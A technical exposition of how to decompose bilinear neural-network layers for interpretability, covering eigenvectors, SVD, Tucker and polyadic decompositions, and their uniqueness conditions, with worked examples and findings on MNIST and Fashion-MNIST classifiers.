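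When an output combines two squared terms, the inputs that give the same output form an ellipse in the plane of the two eigenvectors if both eigenvalues are positive, and a hyperbola if their signs differ. Dooms and colleagues describe the sum of two squares as a detector for both patterns at once, and the difference as a detector for one pattern without the other. However, the sum doesn't require both patterns, because a large enough value along either eigenvector can push it over any threshold.

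### Reading an eigenvector

Replacing v with −v doesn't change the output, because (−v · x)² equals (v · x)². Software may return either version, so the positive and negative regions in a picture of the weights can swap between runs. Pearce and colleagues picked the version whose positive part resembled the images that gave the largest contributions. The eigenvalue's sign determines the direction of a term's effect. A nonzero term raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative.

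Equal eigenvalues create a further ambiguity. For the output x1² + x2², (1, 0) and (0, 1) are eigenvectors, but so is any other perpendicular pair, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). If two eigenvalues are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle. It is then safer to interpret the plane they span than either eigenvector alone.

A single eigenvector can also hold two patterns. In one digit classifier, an eigenvector for the digit 1 had 1s at different slants in its positive and negative parts. The patterns were less closely related in a one-layer story model, where the strongest positive eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to "love to" and to text about putting on clothes. In the second case, "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit".

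Such mixtures can arise because they add little error when the patterns rarely appear together. Suppose an output should rise when either of two patterns appears, with strengths p and q. An eigenvector that combines them contributes (p + q)², which is p² + q² + 2pq. If the patterns never appear together, pq is always zero, so this eigenvector gives the same result as two separate ones. Pearce and colleagues expected this problem to be worse in language models, where each input contains only a few of the possible patterns. They suggested that if each handwritten digit filled only one quadrant of its image, a single eigenvector would probably contain unrelated patterns for all four quadrants. The requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular can also split one feature across several eigenvectors or mix features that overlap.

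### Where the output direction comes from

In a shallow classifier, the obvious choice of u is the direction for one class score. But the softmax that turns scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between them, so an eigenvector that raises all ten digit scores equally does not change the prediction. For a task with two classes, True and False, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the difference between the two scores, which is the only direction that affects the prediction.

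The choice of u changed what the eigenvectors captured for "swim". Pearce and colleagues first set u to the unembedding direction for that word, which determines its next-token score. Some of the resulting eigenvectors captured grammar that applies to most verbs, such as the slot after "love to". They then subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, including "run" and "eat". After that, one positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. Some grammar remained, since "love to" still appeared in the strongest positive eigenvector.

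Subtracting the average score for other verbs from one verb's score can change the top eigenvector completely. For example, let g and w be the input's components along two perpendicular directions, where g measures how well a verb would fit the sentence and w measures how much the text is about water. If the score for "swim" is 5g² + w² and the average score for other verbs is 5g², the top eigenvector for "swim" is the grammar direction. The difference is w², so its top eigenvector is the water direction. The first eigenvector explains why "swim" scores high, and the second explains why it scores higher than other verbs do on average.

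The outputs of a layer inside a deep model have no class labels, so u can come from what a later layer reads, or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the network's internal values. Oozeer and colleagues trained a probe on 4,000 mazes, half of them with cheese at a particular position. They used SVD to separate the probe's weights into channels and positions, and took the top channel direction as u. This direction accounted for 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% took 16 directions. The eigenvectors for the top direction therefore cover only part of what the probe detects.

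Sparse autoencoders offer many more candidates for u. An autoencoder measures each feature by taking the dot product of the layer's output with an encoder direction, then sets weak values to zero. If u is the encoder direction, x^T Q x is the feature's strength before weak values are set to zero.

How well the top eigenvectors approximate a feature depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of a 16-layer language model, each for twice as long as the one before. For every feature, they compared its actual strength with an approximation from the top two eigenvectors. The average correlation rose from 0.17 for the shortest training run to 0.59 for the longest, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights were the same throughout, so a low correlation may mean that the autoencoder is poor rather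 than that the layer's computation is complicated. The usual measures of autoencoder quality would barely reveal the difference.

### Computing cost

The method takes little computation for one output direction. Q can be computed without building B, because Q is the symmetric part of W^T D V, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the entries of P^T u, one per hidden unit. With 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, forming Q takes about 540 million multiplications. The time for the eigendecomposition grows with the cube of the number of inputs, as *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) notes for matrices of this kind.

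Memory is a bigger problem for methods that need the whole tensor B. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, B would take up about 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and Q 67 megabytes. Finding only the top few eigenvectors doesn't require storing even Q, because standard iterative algorithms need only the product of Q with a vector, which can be computed from W, V and their transposes.

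Interpreting the results takes more effort than computing them. A full set of independent output directions recovers all of B, but with 512 outputs and 512 inputs, there are up to 262,144 eigenvectors to interpret. Eigenvectors for the same output are perpendicular, but those for different outputs can overlap, so the same input pattern may appear many times in slightly different forms.

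## Singular value and tensor decompositions of a whole layer

The eigenvector method needs an output direction, and a layer in the middle of a deep network may not have a good candidate. In that case, one can decompose B as a whole and obtain the output directions from the decomposition.

### SVD of the flattened tensor

Pearce and colleagues describe the simplest way to do this. After symmetrising B, write out the entries of each slice in one long row. The tensor becomes a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and this matrix has an ordinary SVD. Each term consists of a singular value σ_i, an output direction u_i of length 1, and a right singular vector, which one can fold back into a square matrix. Multiplying that square matrix by σ_i gives the interaction matrix Q_i for the output direction u_i. The layer then computes

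output = sum over i of u_i · (x^T Q_i x)

and each Q_i has an eigendecomposition. So SVD chooses the output directions, and the eigenvector method explains each of them.

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, y1 = x1·x2 + x3² and y2 = x1·x2 − x3². Leaving out the columns that contain only zeros, the flattened matrix is

```
       x1·x2  x2·x1  x3·x3
y1  |   1/2    1/2     1  |
y2  |   1/2    1/2    -1  |
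```

Each output mixes x3² with x1·x2, but the difference of the rows contains only x3², and their sum contains only x1·x2. SVD finds these two combinations. The first term has singular value √2, output direction (1, −1)/√2, and an interaction matrix that gives √2·x3². The second has singular value 1, output direction (1, 1)/√2, and an interaction matrix that gives √2·x1·x2. Eigendecomposition then leaves x3² as it is and splits x1·x2 into the squares of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2.

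Symmetrising before the SVD matters here. Suppose W and V put the whole weight of x1·x2 into one column, so that the rows are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The function is the same, but the rows are now perpendicular and equally long. Both singular values are √2, so every perpendicular pair of output directions is equally valid, and SVD may return y1 and y2.

There is no need to build the flattened matrix. For a layer with 512 outputs, the output directions are the eigenvectors of the 512-by-512 matrix P K P^T, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. K has one row and one column per hidden unit. If w_h and v_h are the input weights of unit h, then

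K_hg = ½ [(w_h · w_g)(v_h · v_g) + (w_h · v_g)(v_h · w_g)]

In the example, K has 1/2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the squared singular values 2 and 1. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* uses a similar shortcut to train on products of inputs without writing them all out.

Keeping the k largest terms gives the closest tensor to B, by total squared error in the weights, that uses only k output directions. As with eigenvalues, error in the weights does not exactly match error in the outputs. In the example, the x3² term has twice the total squared weight of the x1·x2 term, but its mean squared output under the Gaussian metric of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is three times as large (6 compared with 2).

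The ranking also depends on the scale of the outputs. If y2 were ten times larger and the next layer's weights on it ten times smaller, the network would behave identically, but the top output direction would lie almost exactly along y2 and mix x3² with x1·x2 again. The method is better justified when the outputs share a natural scale, as class scores do. Pearce and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier and found that the leading directions separated groups of digits. They expect it to be more useful for models with more classes.

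### Higher-order SVD and the Tucker form

Pearce and colleagues call this procedure higher-order SVD. The full method of that name, which De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle published in 2000, flattens the tensor along every axis in turn. For B, that means a matrix with one row per output and two matrices with one row per input. If B is symmetrised, the two input matrices have the same singular values and directions, so the method yields one perpendicular set of output directions and one perpendicular set of input directions. With these as the columns of U and E,

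B_ijk = sum over a, b and c of G_abc · U_ia · E_jb · E_kc

where the core tensor G holds the weight on each pair of input directions for each output direction. This is a Tucker decomposition. Tarasov and colleagues describe the version that compresses a single axis, called Tucker-1, as a truncated SVD along that axis, so the procedure of Pearce and colleagues is Tucker-1 along the output axis.

The input directions show which parts of the input space the layer uses for any output; the output flattening does not show this. If only 40 of 512 input singular values were clearly above zero, one could ignore the other 472 directions for every output. In the three-input example, x3 has an input singular value of √2, while x1 and x2 each have about 0.71. Because those two values are equal, the method may return any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane of x1 and x2.

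The price of sharing one set of input directions is that G usually contains cross terms, which the eigenvectors of a single Q avoid.

The Tucker form is also far from unique. Tarasov and colleagues point out that one can multiply a factor matrix such as U by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the core. Higher-order SVD selects one version by requiring perpendicular directions, but nothing about the layer makes that version special, and Tarasov and colleagues conclude that Tucker factors are not directly interpretable. However, *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) describes computing a good Tucker approximation as a tractable and well-posed problem, with stable algorithms built on SVD.

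### When the true directions are not perpendicular

Suppose an output is the sum of two squared pattern detectors, (a · x)² + (b · x)², with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The patterns overlap, since the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The interaction matrix is

```
Q = aa^T + bb^T = | 1.36  0.48 |
                  | 0.48  0.64 |
```

with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), which are the directions of a + b and a − b. Someone who read them as features would find a blend of the two patterns and a contrast between them, but neither pattern itself. Features in superposition overlap in just this way, and Pearce and colleagues expect perpendicular eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

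No analysis of this one output can recover a and b, because Q does not determine them. The vectors (1.08, 0.64) and (0.44, −0.48) give exactly the same matrix, as do infinitely many other pairs. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) states more generally that a matrix decomposition can be unique only if the matrix has rank one or the components meet a strong condition such as orthogonality.

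A second output can remove the ambiguity. Suppose it uses the same patterns with different weights, so that its matrix is Q2 = aa^T + 2bb^T. Multiplying Q2 by the inverse of Q gives

```
Q2 · Q^-1 = | 1  0.75 |
            | 0  2    |
```

The eigenvectors of this matrix are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are exactly a and b. They don't have to be perpendicular because the matrix isn't symmetric. The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are the ratios of each pattern's weight in the second output to its weight in the first. This procedure is a form of simultaneous diagonalisation, which looks for one set of directions in which both matrices become sums of squares without cross terms.

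SVD of the flattened tensor does not recover a and b even with both outputs. Its top term accounts for 99% of the total squared weight, but that term's interaction matrix is about 1.4·aa^T + 2.2·bb^T, which again mixes the two patterns. SVD could recover the patterns only if a and b were perpendicular and their output weights, (1, 1) and (1, 2), were also perpendicular.

With more than two outputs, one can apply the procedure to two random mixtures of slices. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) restates the conditions under which this works. The input directions must be linearly independent, so there can't be more patterns than inputs. No two patterns may have proportional output weights. If b had weights (2, 2), for example, both outputs would weight a and b in the ratio 1 to 2, and the ambiguity would return. Nearly proportional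 weights also cause trouble. Weights of (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) would give eigenvalues of 1 and 1.01, which are too close for reliable eigenvectors. *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) reduces some harder cases to an eigenvalue problem of the same kind.

### Hidden units as a polyadic decomposition

The patterns a and b, together with their output weights, form a polyadic (CP) decomposition. Each term combines three vectors, here one of output weights and two of input weights. The weights of a bilinear layer already give one such decomposition, in which each hidden unit contributes a term that combines a column of P, a row of W and a row of V. The *Tensor Cookbook* (2026) distinguishes the number of terms in a given decomposition from the rank of the tensor, which is the smallest number of terms that can express it. The hidden width of a layer is therefore an upper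 limit on the rank of its unsymmetrised tensor.

Unlike an SVD, a polyadic decomposition doesn't require perpendicular vectors, and it can still be unique. The best-known condition comes from Joseph Kruskal and uses a quantity called the k-rank. As Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, define it, the k-rank of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that every k of them are linearly independent. Write k_P, k_W and k_V for the k-ranks of the columns of P, the rows of W and the rows of V. If the number of terms R satisfies

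R ≤ (k_P + k_W + k_V − 2) / 2

then the tensor has rank R, and the decomposition is unique apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of vectors within a term. The example with a and b passes when it has two outputs, because all three k-ranks are 2 and the limit is also 2. With one output, k_P falls to 1 and the limit to 1.5, so two terms are too many.

Transformer MLP layers commonly have four times as many hidden units as inputs. With d inputs and d outputs, no k-rank can exceed d, so Kruskal's condition can hold for at most 1.5d − 1 hidden units. For d = 512 that is 767, but the layer has 2,048, so it fails the condition whatever its weights are. Its decomposition may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) stresses.

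Weaker conditions cover generic weights, meaning all weights except a set that a random draw from a continuous distribution would hit with probability zero. For 512 inputs and outputs, the limits are:

| Condition | Largest hidden width covered |
|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition | 767 |
| New bound of Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) | 1,000 |
| d³/(3d − 2) − d, an earlier bound they list | 86,983 |
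| Bound reported by Borsoi and colleagues | 87,494 |

A layer with 2,048 hidden units fails the first two conditions but easily meets the others. Under the earlier bound, a hidden width of 4d passes when d is at least 15.

Trained weights are not random draws, however, and training might well push them into the exceptional set. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that uniqueness requires all three k-ranks to be at least 2. Two hidden units with the same row w in W already violate this. Together they compute

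(w · x) · [p1·(v1 · x) + p2·(v2 · x)]

and the bracket is a rank-two matrix applied to x, which one can split into two terms in infinitely many ways. Checking for proportional rows is easy, but computing full k-ranks means examining an enormous number of subsets of the units.

### Uniqueness for the function

These bounds apply to the unsymmetrised B, whose antisymmetric part does not affect the output. For interpretability, it matters more whether the layer's function determines its hidden units, so the symmetrised tensor is the one to examine.

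Since a symmetrised hidden unit is generally a difference of two squares, a layer with 2,048 units now has a polyadic decomposition with up to 4,096 terms, and this one is certainly not unique. For instance,

x1² − x2² = (5·x1 + 4·x2)²/9 − (4·x1 + 5·x2)²/9

One can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the two squares together, so that each term consists of one vector of output weights and one matrix of rank two. This is a block term decomposition. For blocks of rank two in a 512-by-512-by-512 tensor, a generic bound proved by Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018) guarantees uniqueness for up to 512 terms, one per output. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (Yang, 2013) gives a weaker guarantee, that a generic sum of this kind has only finitely many decompositions, which holds for up to 2,048 terms. Both results are about generic blocks and need not apply to symmetric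 blocks, which are a special case.

A more general theorem fills this gap. Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, study sums of terms drawn from any family that changes of basis map to itself. Symmetrised hidden units are such a family. Each has 3·512 − 2 = 1,534 free parameters, since two of the three scalings are redundant, and the symmetrised tensors form a space of 512 × 131,328 = 67,239,936 dimensions. The theorem guarantees finitely many decompositions for generic sums of up to

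67,239,936 / 1,534 − 1,534 ≈ 42,299 terms

A result of Massarenti and Mella, which they quote, then gives uniqueness for up to 42,298 units. The result requires the tangent space at a unit to almost determine the unit, which holds here because the layer has more than one output. By the same count, uniqueness holds for a hidden width of 4d when d is at least 41.

For almost all weights, the function that a standard-width bilinear layer computes determines its hidden units, up to their order, their scaling and an exchange of w with v. This is of limited help for interpretability, because an exact decomposition with as few terms as possible would return the layer's original hidden units, and features seldom correspond to single hidden units.

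One can find something new only by accepting an approximation with fewer terms or by looking for a larger set of terms that is preferable for another reason, such as sparsity. The uniqueness theorems don't help with the larger set, because a decomposition with more terms than the rank is never unique, if only because one can split any term into two halves.

### Why low-rank approximation is difficult

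Truncating a matrix's SVD gives the best approximation of any chosen rank, but polyadic decompositions of tensors have no comparable guarantee. Finding a tensor's rank is NP-hard, and Tarasov and colleagues note that a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist. They also note that this happens for a set of tensors with positive volume, so these cases are not rare exceptions.

A layer with two outputs, y1 = x1² and y2 = 2·x1·x2, shows what goes wrong. Writing both outputs exactly as weighted sums of squares takes three squares: x1², x2² and (x1 + x2)². But two squares, x1² and (x1 + x2/n)², give y1 exactly and come close to y2:

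n·(x1 + x2/n)² − n·x1² = 2·x1·x2 + x2²/n

With n = 100, the error is x2²/100 and the output weights are 100 and −100. Raising n to 10,000 makes the error a hundred times smaller and the weights a hundred times larger. A larger n always reduces the error, so there is no best approximation. A fitting algorithm that reduces the error step by step ends up with two almost identical patterns that almost cancel, which is useless as an explanation.

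A tensor's border rank is the number of terms needed to approximate it arbitrarily closely. Here the border rank is two, although the rank is three. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) proves that border rank equals rank for tensors that satisfy Kruskal's condition, but layers of standard width don't satisfy it.

The *Tensor Cookbook* notes that a tensor's rank can depend on whether the decomposition uses real or complex numbers. For example, the symmetrised tensor for x1² − x2² and 2·x1·x2 has rank three over the real numbers and rank two over the complex numbers.

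Despite these results, Borsoi and colleagues report that local optimisation often performs well in practice, and that efficient algorithms exist under additional conditions. Constraints such as sparsity or non-negativity also make the fit more stable, according to Tarasov and colleagues. But the fitted decomposition then depends on the chosen constraint and number of terms as well as on the layer, so it is worth checking whether it stays similar when either choice changes.

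### Rebuilding the layer from several outputs

Someone who has eigenvectors for many output directions, such as the encoder directions of a sparse autoencoder, may want to combine them into a description of the whole layer. Simply adding them up would count the shared part of similar directions more than once. Pearce and colleagues correct for this with the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that aren't square. Put the output directions u_k into the columns of a matrix U, and let u_k⁺ be row k of its pseudo-inverse. If the directions span the output space,

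output = sum over k of u_k⁺ · (x^T Q_k x)

where Q_k is the interaction matrix for u_k. Replacing each Q_k with its eigendecomposition gives a polyadic decomposition of B made of squares.

In the three-input example, take the output directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which measure y1 and y1 + y2. The rows of the inverse are (1, −1) and (0, 1), so

output = (1, −1)·(x1·x2 + x3²) + (0, 1)·(2·x1·x2)

which gives back y1 and y2. The first interaction matrix has three nonzero eigenvalues and the second has two, for a total of five squares. SVD of the flattened tensor needs only three. The extra squares are repeats, since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 appear once for each output direction.

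Pearce and colleagues recover each Q_k from the rebuilt tensor using the fact that u_k times u_j⁺ is 1 when k equals j and 0 otherwise. This holds only for linearly independent directions, so it fails when there are more directions than outputs, although the rebuilding formula remains exact. If the directions don't span the output space, as with ten class directions for 512 outputs, the formula returns only the part of the output that lies in their span. This is enough for a classifier, because the class scores depend only on that part.

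### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it is not unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors for one output | An output direction | An exact sum of squares; the closest matrix of each rank | Signs; directions with equal eigenvalues |
| SVD of the flattened tensor | Only the weights | The closest tensor for each number of output directions | Signs; directions with equal singular values |
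| Higher-order SVD, a Tucker form | Only the weights | One perpendicular set of directions for outputs and one for inputs | As for SVD; other Tucker forms allow any change of basis |
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | At least two outputs; linearly independent input directions | Exact recovery of patterns that are not perpendicular | Order and scale; patterns with proportional output weights |
| Polyadic decomposition | A chosen number of terms | Uniqueness under Kruskal's condition or for generic weights within the bounds | Order and scale; any number of terms above the rank |
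| Block terms of rank two | A chosen number of terms | The layer's own hidden units, for generic weights within the bounds | Order and scale; exchange of w and v |
| Eigenvectors for several outputs, with a pseudo-inverse | Directions that span the output space | An exact copy of the layer | Depends on the directions chosen; repeats shared patterns |

SVD of the flattened tensor is a sensible first step because it always exists and requires no choices. If its terms look like blends of several patterns, simultaneous diagonalisation can test whether a few overlapping patterns explain several outputs at once.

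None of these methods looks for sparse features directly. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to B itself, which would drop the requirement of perpendicular directions. The closest later work, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trains a dictionary whose entries are products of two weighted sums, (l · x)(r · x). The dictionary has more entries than the input has dimensions, and the entries don't have to be perpendicular. One version of the training objective rewards good reconstruction from the first k entries for every k, which ranks the entries much as singular values would. But the autoencoder learns its entries from a model's activations, so they describe the vectors that pass through the model rather than the computation a layer's weights perform on them.

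## What the components look like in trained image classifiers

Any bilinear layer has eigenvectors, even one with random weights. To see whether training produces eigenvectors that people can recognise, Pearce and colleagues trained small image classifiers, whose eigenvectors can be drawn as pictures. They used MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 images of clothes and shoes in the same format.

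### From eigenvectors to pixels

The classifier has three parts. An embedding matrix E turns the 784 pixel values p into a vector x with 512 entries. The bilinear layer computes Wx and Vx, each with 512 entries, and multiplies them entry by entry. A final matrix, the head, turns the 512 products into ten class scores, so it takes the place of P. The models in the 2024 workshop paper had the same structure but used 300 entries instead of 512.

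An eigenvector v has one weight for each entry of x, and these entries don't correspond to pixels. But the embedding is linear, so

v · x = v · (E p) = (E^T v) · p

The vector E^T v has 784 weights, one per pixel, and can be displayed as an image with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. Multiplying each weight by the matching pixel of an input image and adding up the results gives exactly the v · x that the layer squares.

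Unlike the eigenvectors, the pictures need not be perpendicular and can differ in length. A picture twice as long contributes four times as much to the score for the same eigenvalue, so ranking by eigenvalue ignores how strongly the embedding amplifies each direction. Decomposing E^T Q E, the interaction matrix for the pixels, would avoid both problems.

### Strokes, whole digits and garment edges

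On MNIST, the top positive eigenvector for a digit usually shows a curve segment typical of that digit or resembles the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The first positive eigenvector for 2 matches the bottom of the digit, and the second positive eigenvector for 6 matches the whole digit.

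Negative eigenvectors tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into a different one. The first negative eigenvector for 4 highlights a region where added ink would probably make a 9. For 5, one pattern is an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. Pearce and colleagues found the negative eigenvectors somewhat less intuitive than the positive ones, but their eigenvalues are larger in all four spectra that the ICLR paper shows for the standard training setup:

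| Digit | Largest positive eigenvalue | Largest negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.17 |

Showing only the top positive eigenvectors therefore leaves out the largest term for each of these digits. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 contributed about equally to their scores, and the classifier got the answer right because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8.

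Whether the top eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits also depends on how they are ranked. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues chose the eigenvectors with the highest average contribution on real images. Those for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resembled whole digits, while those for 4 and 5 emphasised parts. They note that this ranking favours whole digits because these overlap more with the input images.

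In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activate the first positive eigenvector for 1 are all 4s, so calling it a "1 detector" based on its picture alone would be misleading. The first negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so the two contributions probably cancel on 4s.

On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors work as local edge detectors. For example, they pick out the gap between trouser legs, or the neck and sleeves of shirts, pullovers and coats. Brightness in an eigenvector's positive regions cancels brightness in its negative regions, so an eigenvector with a positive and a negative region side by side responds to an edge between them, whichever side is brighter.

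### How many eigenvectors matter

For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are clearly different from zero. In the workshop models, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

To measure the number of important eigenvalues, Pearce and colleagues divided the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. The result varied with the training settings and reached about 180. For comparison, a large random symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries gives about 0.72 times the number of eigenvalues, or 369 for 512 eigenvalues.

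The value can exceed 100 even when only a few eigenvalues stand out in a plot. For example, ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and 502 of 0.005 give a value of about 109, although the ten large ones account for almost 90% of the total squared weight. The number of important eigenvectors therefore depends on the long tail of small eigenvalues, which training choices can change a great deal.

### Noise and weight decay

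The clean eigenvector pictures come from models trained with added noise. Without the noise, the eigenvectors have large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink, probably because the model has overfitted to a few unusual training images.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removes these edge weights. If the noise on each pixel has variance s², the resulting noise in v · x has variance s² times the sum of the squared pixel weights. A large weight on an edge pixel increases this variance on every training image but helps only on the few images with ink there, so training tends to shrink it.

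Pearce and colleagues trained five models with noise levels from 0 to 1, on a scale where an average digit measures about 0.3. Test accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% at the next two levels, then fell to 97.8% and, with the most noise, 97.2%. The eigenvectors looked more like digits as the noise increased, so the most digit-like ones came from the least accurate model.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues added what they call latent noise to the input of every layer, with a standard deviation one third that of the input. On its own, this raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. On MNIST's usual 10,000 test images, that is 29 more classified correctly, a gain small enough that a different random seed might change it. In the later experiments, noise on the internal activations had no measurable effect, so the benefit of latent noise probably came mostly from the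 noise on the images.

Weight decay mainly affects the eigenvalues, pushing the long tail towards zero and leaving fewer eigenvectors to examine. In the workshop paper, it also removed fine-grained speckle from the eigenvector images and lowered accuracy, but the ICLR paper reports no significant effect on the eigenvectors.

The ICLR paper also contradicts itself about noise. Its main text states that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, but the appendix it cites reports that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The appendix is more reliable because it contains the measurements. It also shows that noise concentrates the top eigenvectors on fewer pixels. However, their effective pixel count, calculated in the same way as for the eigenvalues, stays between roughly 280 and 400 out of 784, so even the clean-looking eigenvectors are spread over a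 large part of the image.

Pearce and colleagues tried several other training choices:

- Turning random pixels black or white lowered both accuracy and interpretability.
- Smooth patches of noise did not fix the overfitting and gave the worst results of the three kinds of image noise.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect even at rates above 0.5.
- Rotating or blurring the training images made the patterns broader or smoother but left the edge weights in place unless they also added noise.
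- Shifting the images by up to 7 pixels cost about one percentage point of accuracy and split patterns into several eigenvectors, each detecting the same shape in a different place.

The result for shifted images suggests that the short lists of eigenvectors partly reflect how MNIST was prepared. Its digits are centred, so one template per stroke covers most images. A classifier for objects that can appear anywhere would need many copies of each template.

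Clean pictures of a model's components are weaker evidence when the training settings were chosen to produce them. In the workshop paper, models trained with both latent noise and weight decay were as accurate as models trained with neither, and Pearce and colleagues used the regularised models for their main figures. They suggest that regularisation may help find the more interpretable weights among many sets that perform equally well. The clean pictures therefore show that a good digit classifier can have recognisable components, but not that a typical one does. The messy pictures are just as exact, and they reveal a fault in the unregularised models that barely shows up in test accuracy. Pearce and colleagues later used the edge weights to make such a model misclassify images.

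### Output directions from the whole layer

All the pictures so far require choosing a digit first. Pearce and colleagues also applied SVD to the flattened tensor of their MNIST model, which finds output directions shared by several digits. The first direction separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second separates digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Later directions often highlight parts of digits that seem meaningful but are harder to describe.

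The paper concludes that the SVD results for MNIST are "not particularly more interpretable" than decomposing by digit. With ten class scores there can be at most ten terms, so SVD has little to condense. The first two singular values, 0.63 and 0.56, are also fairly close, so the two directions may not be stable. Checking whether the split between vertical and horizontal strokes reappears in other training runs would help show whether it is a property of the task.

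### Agreement between training runs

Pearce and colleagues did make this check for the digit eigenvectors. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 to 1,000, five times each, and compared eigenvectors of the same rank between runs of the same size. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top eigenvectors had similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, generally higher for larger models. Two random directions in 784 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.03, ignoring the sign.

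Agreement is weaker further down the list. One likely reason is that neighbouring eigenvalues, such as 0.11 and 0.10 for the digit 5, are so close that their eigenvectors can rotate or swap places between runs. The workshop paper accounts for swaps by comparing each eigenvector with its best match instead of the one of equal rank. This gave similarities of around 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit in models of the same size. Models with only 30 dimensions reached 0.5 to 0.6 when matched against models with 300. Pearce and colleagues note that pictures with such moderate similarities can still look alike, though a similarity of 0.55 means one picture accounts for only 30% of the other's squared length.

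This agreement makes it very unlikely that the patterns are accidents of the random starting weights. It is weaker evidence that people interpret them correctly, because all the runs used the same data and any distortion from the method would recur in each of them. For example, if a digit's score depends on two overlapping strokes, perpendicular eigenvectors will blend them in much the same way in every run. Random directions are also a lenient baseline, since any two pictures made of smooth strokes in the centre of the image will overlap somewhat. The similarity between eigenvectors for different digits would be a stricter baseline.

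Comparing whole interaction matrices avoids the problem of rotating eigenvectors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did this for a one-layer classifier of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). They first trained it on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. The matrices for 9 from stages with 9 in the data resembled one another and were nearly orthogonal to those from stages without it. Restarting training on the same data did not move the matrix from one group to the other. However, all the stages belonged to one continuous training run, so the experiment doesn't show how similar the matrices from independently trained models would be.

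### Similar pictures from other models

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, applied the procedure of Pearce and colleagues to a layer that isn't bilinear because one branch has an activation function, called SQS. SQS keeps the sign of its input but flattens large values. With their settings, inputs of 0.2, 2 and 10 become about 0.17, 1.0 and 1.7. On both datasets, they again found pictures that they could match to digits and garments. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and none fell below 0.5.

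For this layer, the sum of squared eigenvector terms no longer equals the output, because the eigenvectors don't account for the activation function. The pictures still look convincing, so a recognisable picture doesn't prove that a decomposition describes a layer's computation exactly. For bilinear layers, we know from the algebra that the decomposition is exact. Abohwo and Mosen also chose their settings partly because they gave "the most interpretable eigenvectors", so their replication has the same selection problem as the original.

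A classifier with no hidden layer can also learn weights that look like digits. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) trained a single matrix to map MNIST pixels directly to ten scores. The standard training objective gave 92.50% accuracy and weights that were hard to interpret. An objective that aligns each class's weights with the centre of that class gave 92.49% accuracy and weights that looked like digits, with values almost exactly zero for most pixels near the edge of the image.

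MNIST is an easy case for this kind of inspection because one template per digit is enough to classify more than 90% of images correctly. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is harder. Dooms and colleagues, who later decomposed models with several bilinear layers, report that a linear model reaches only 23% accuracy on SVHN, while a model with one bilinear layer reaches 83.8%.

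## Tests against known answers and by altering the model or its input

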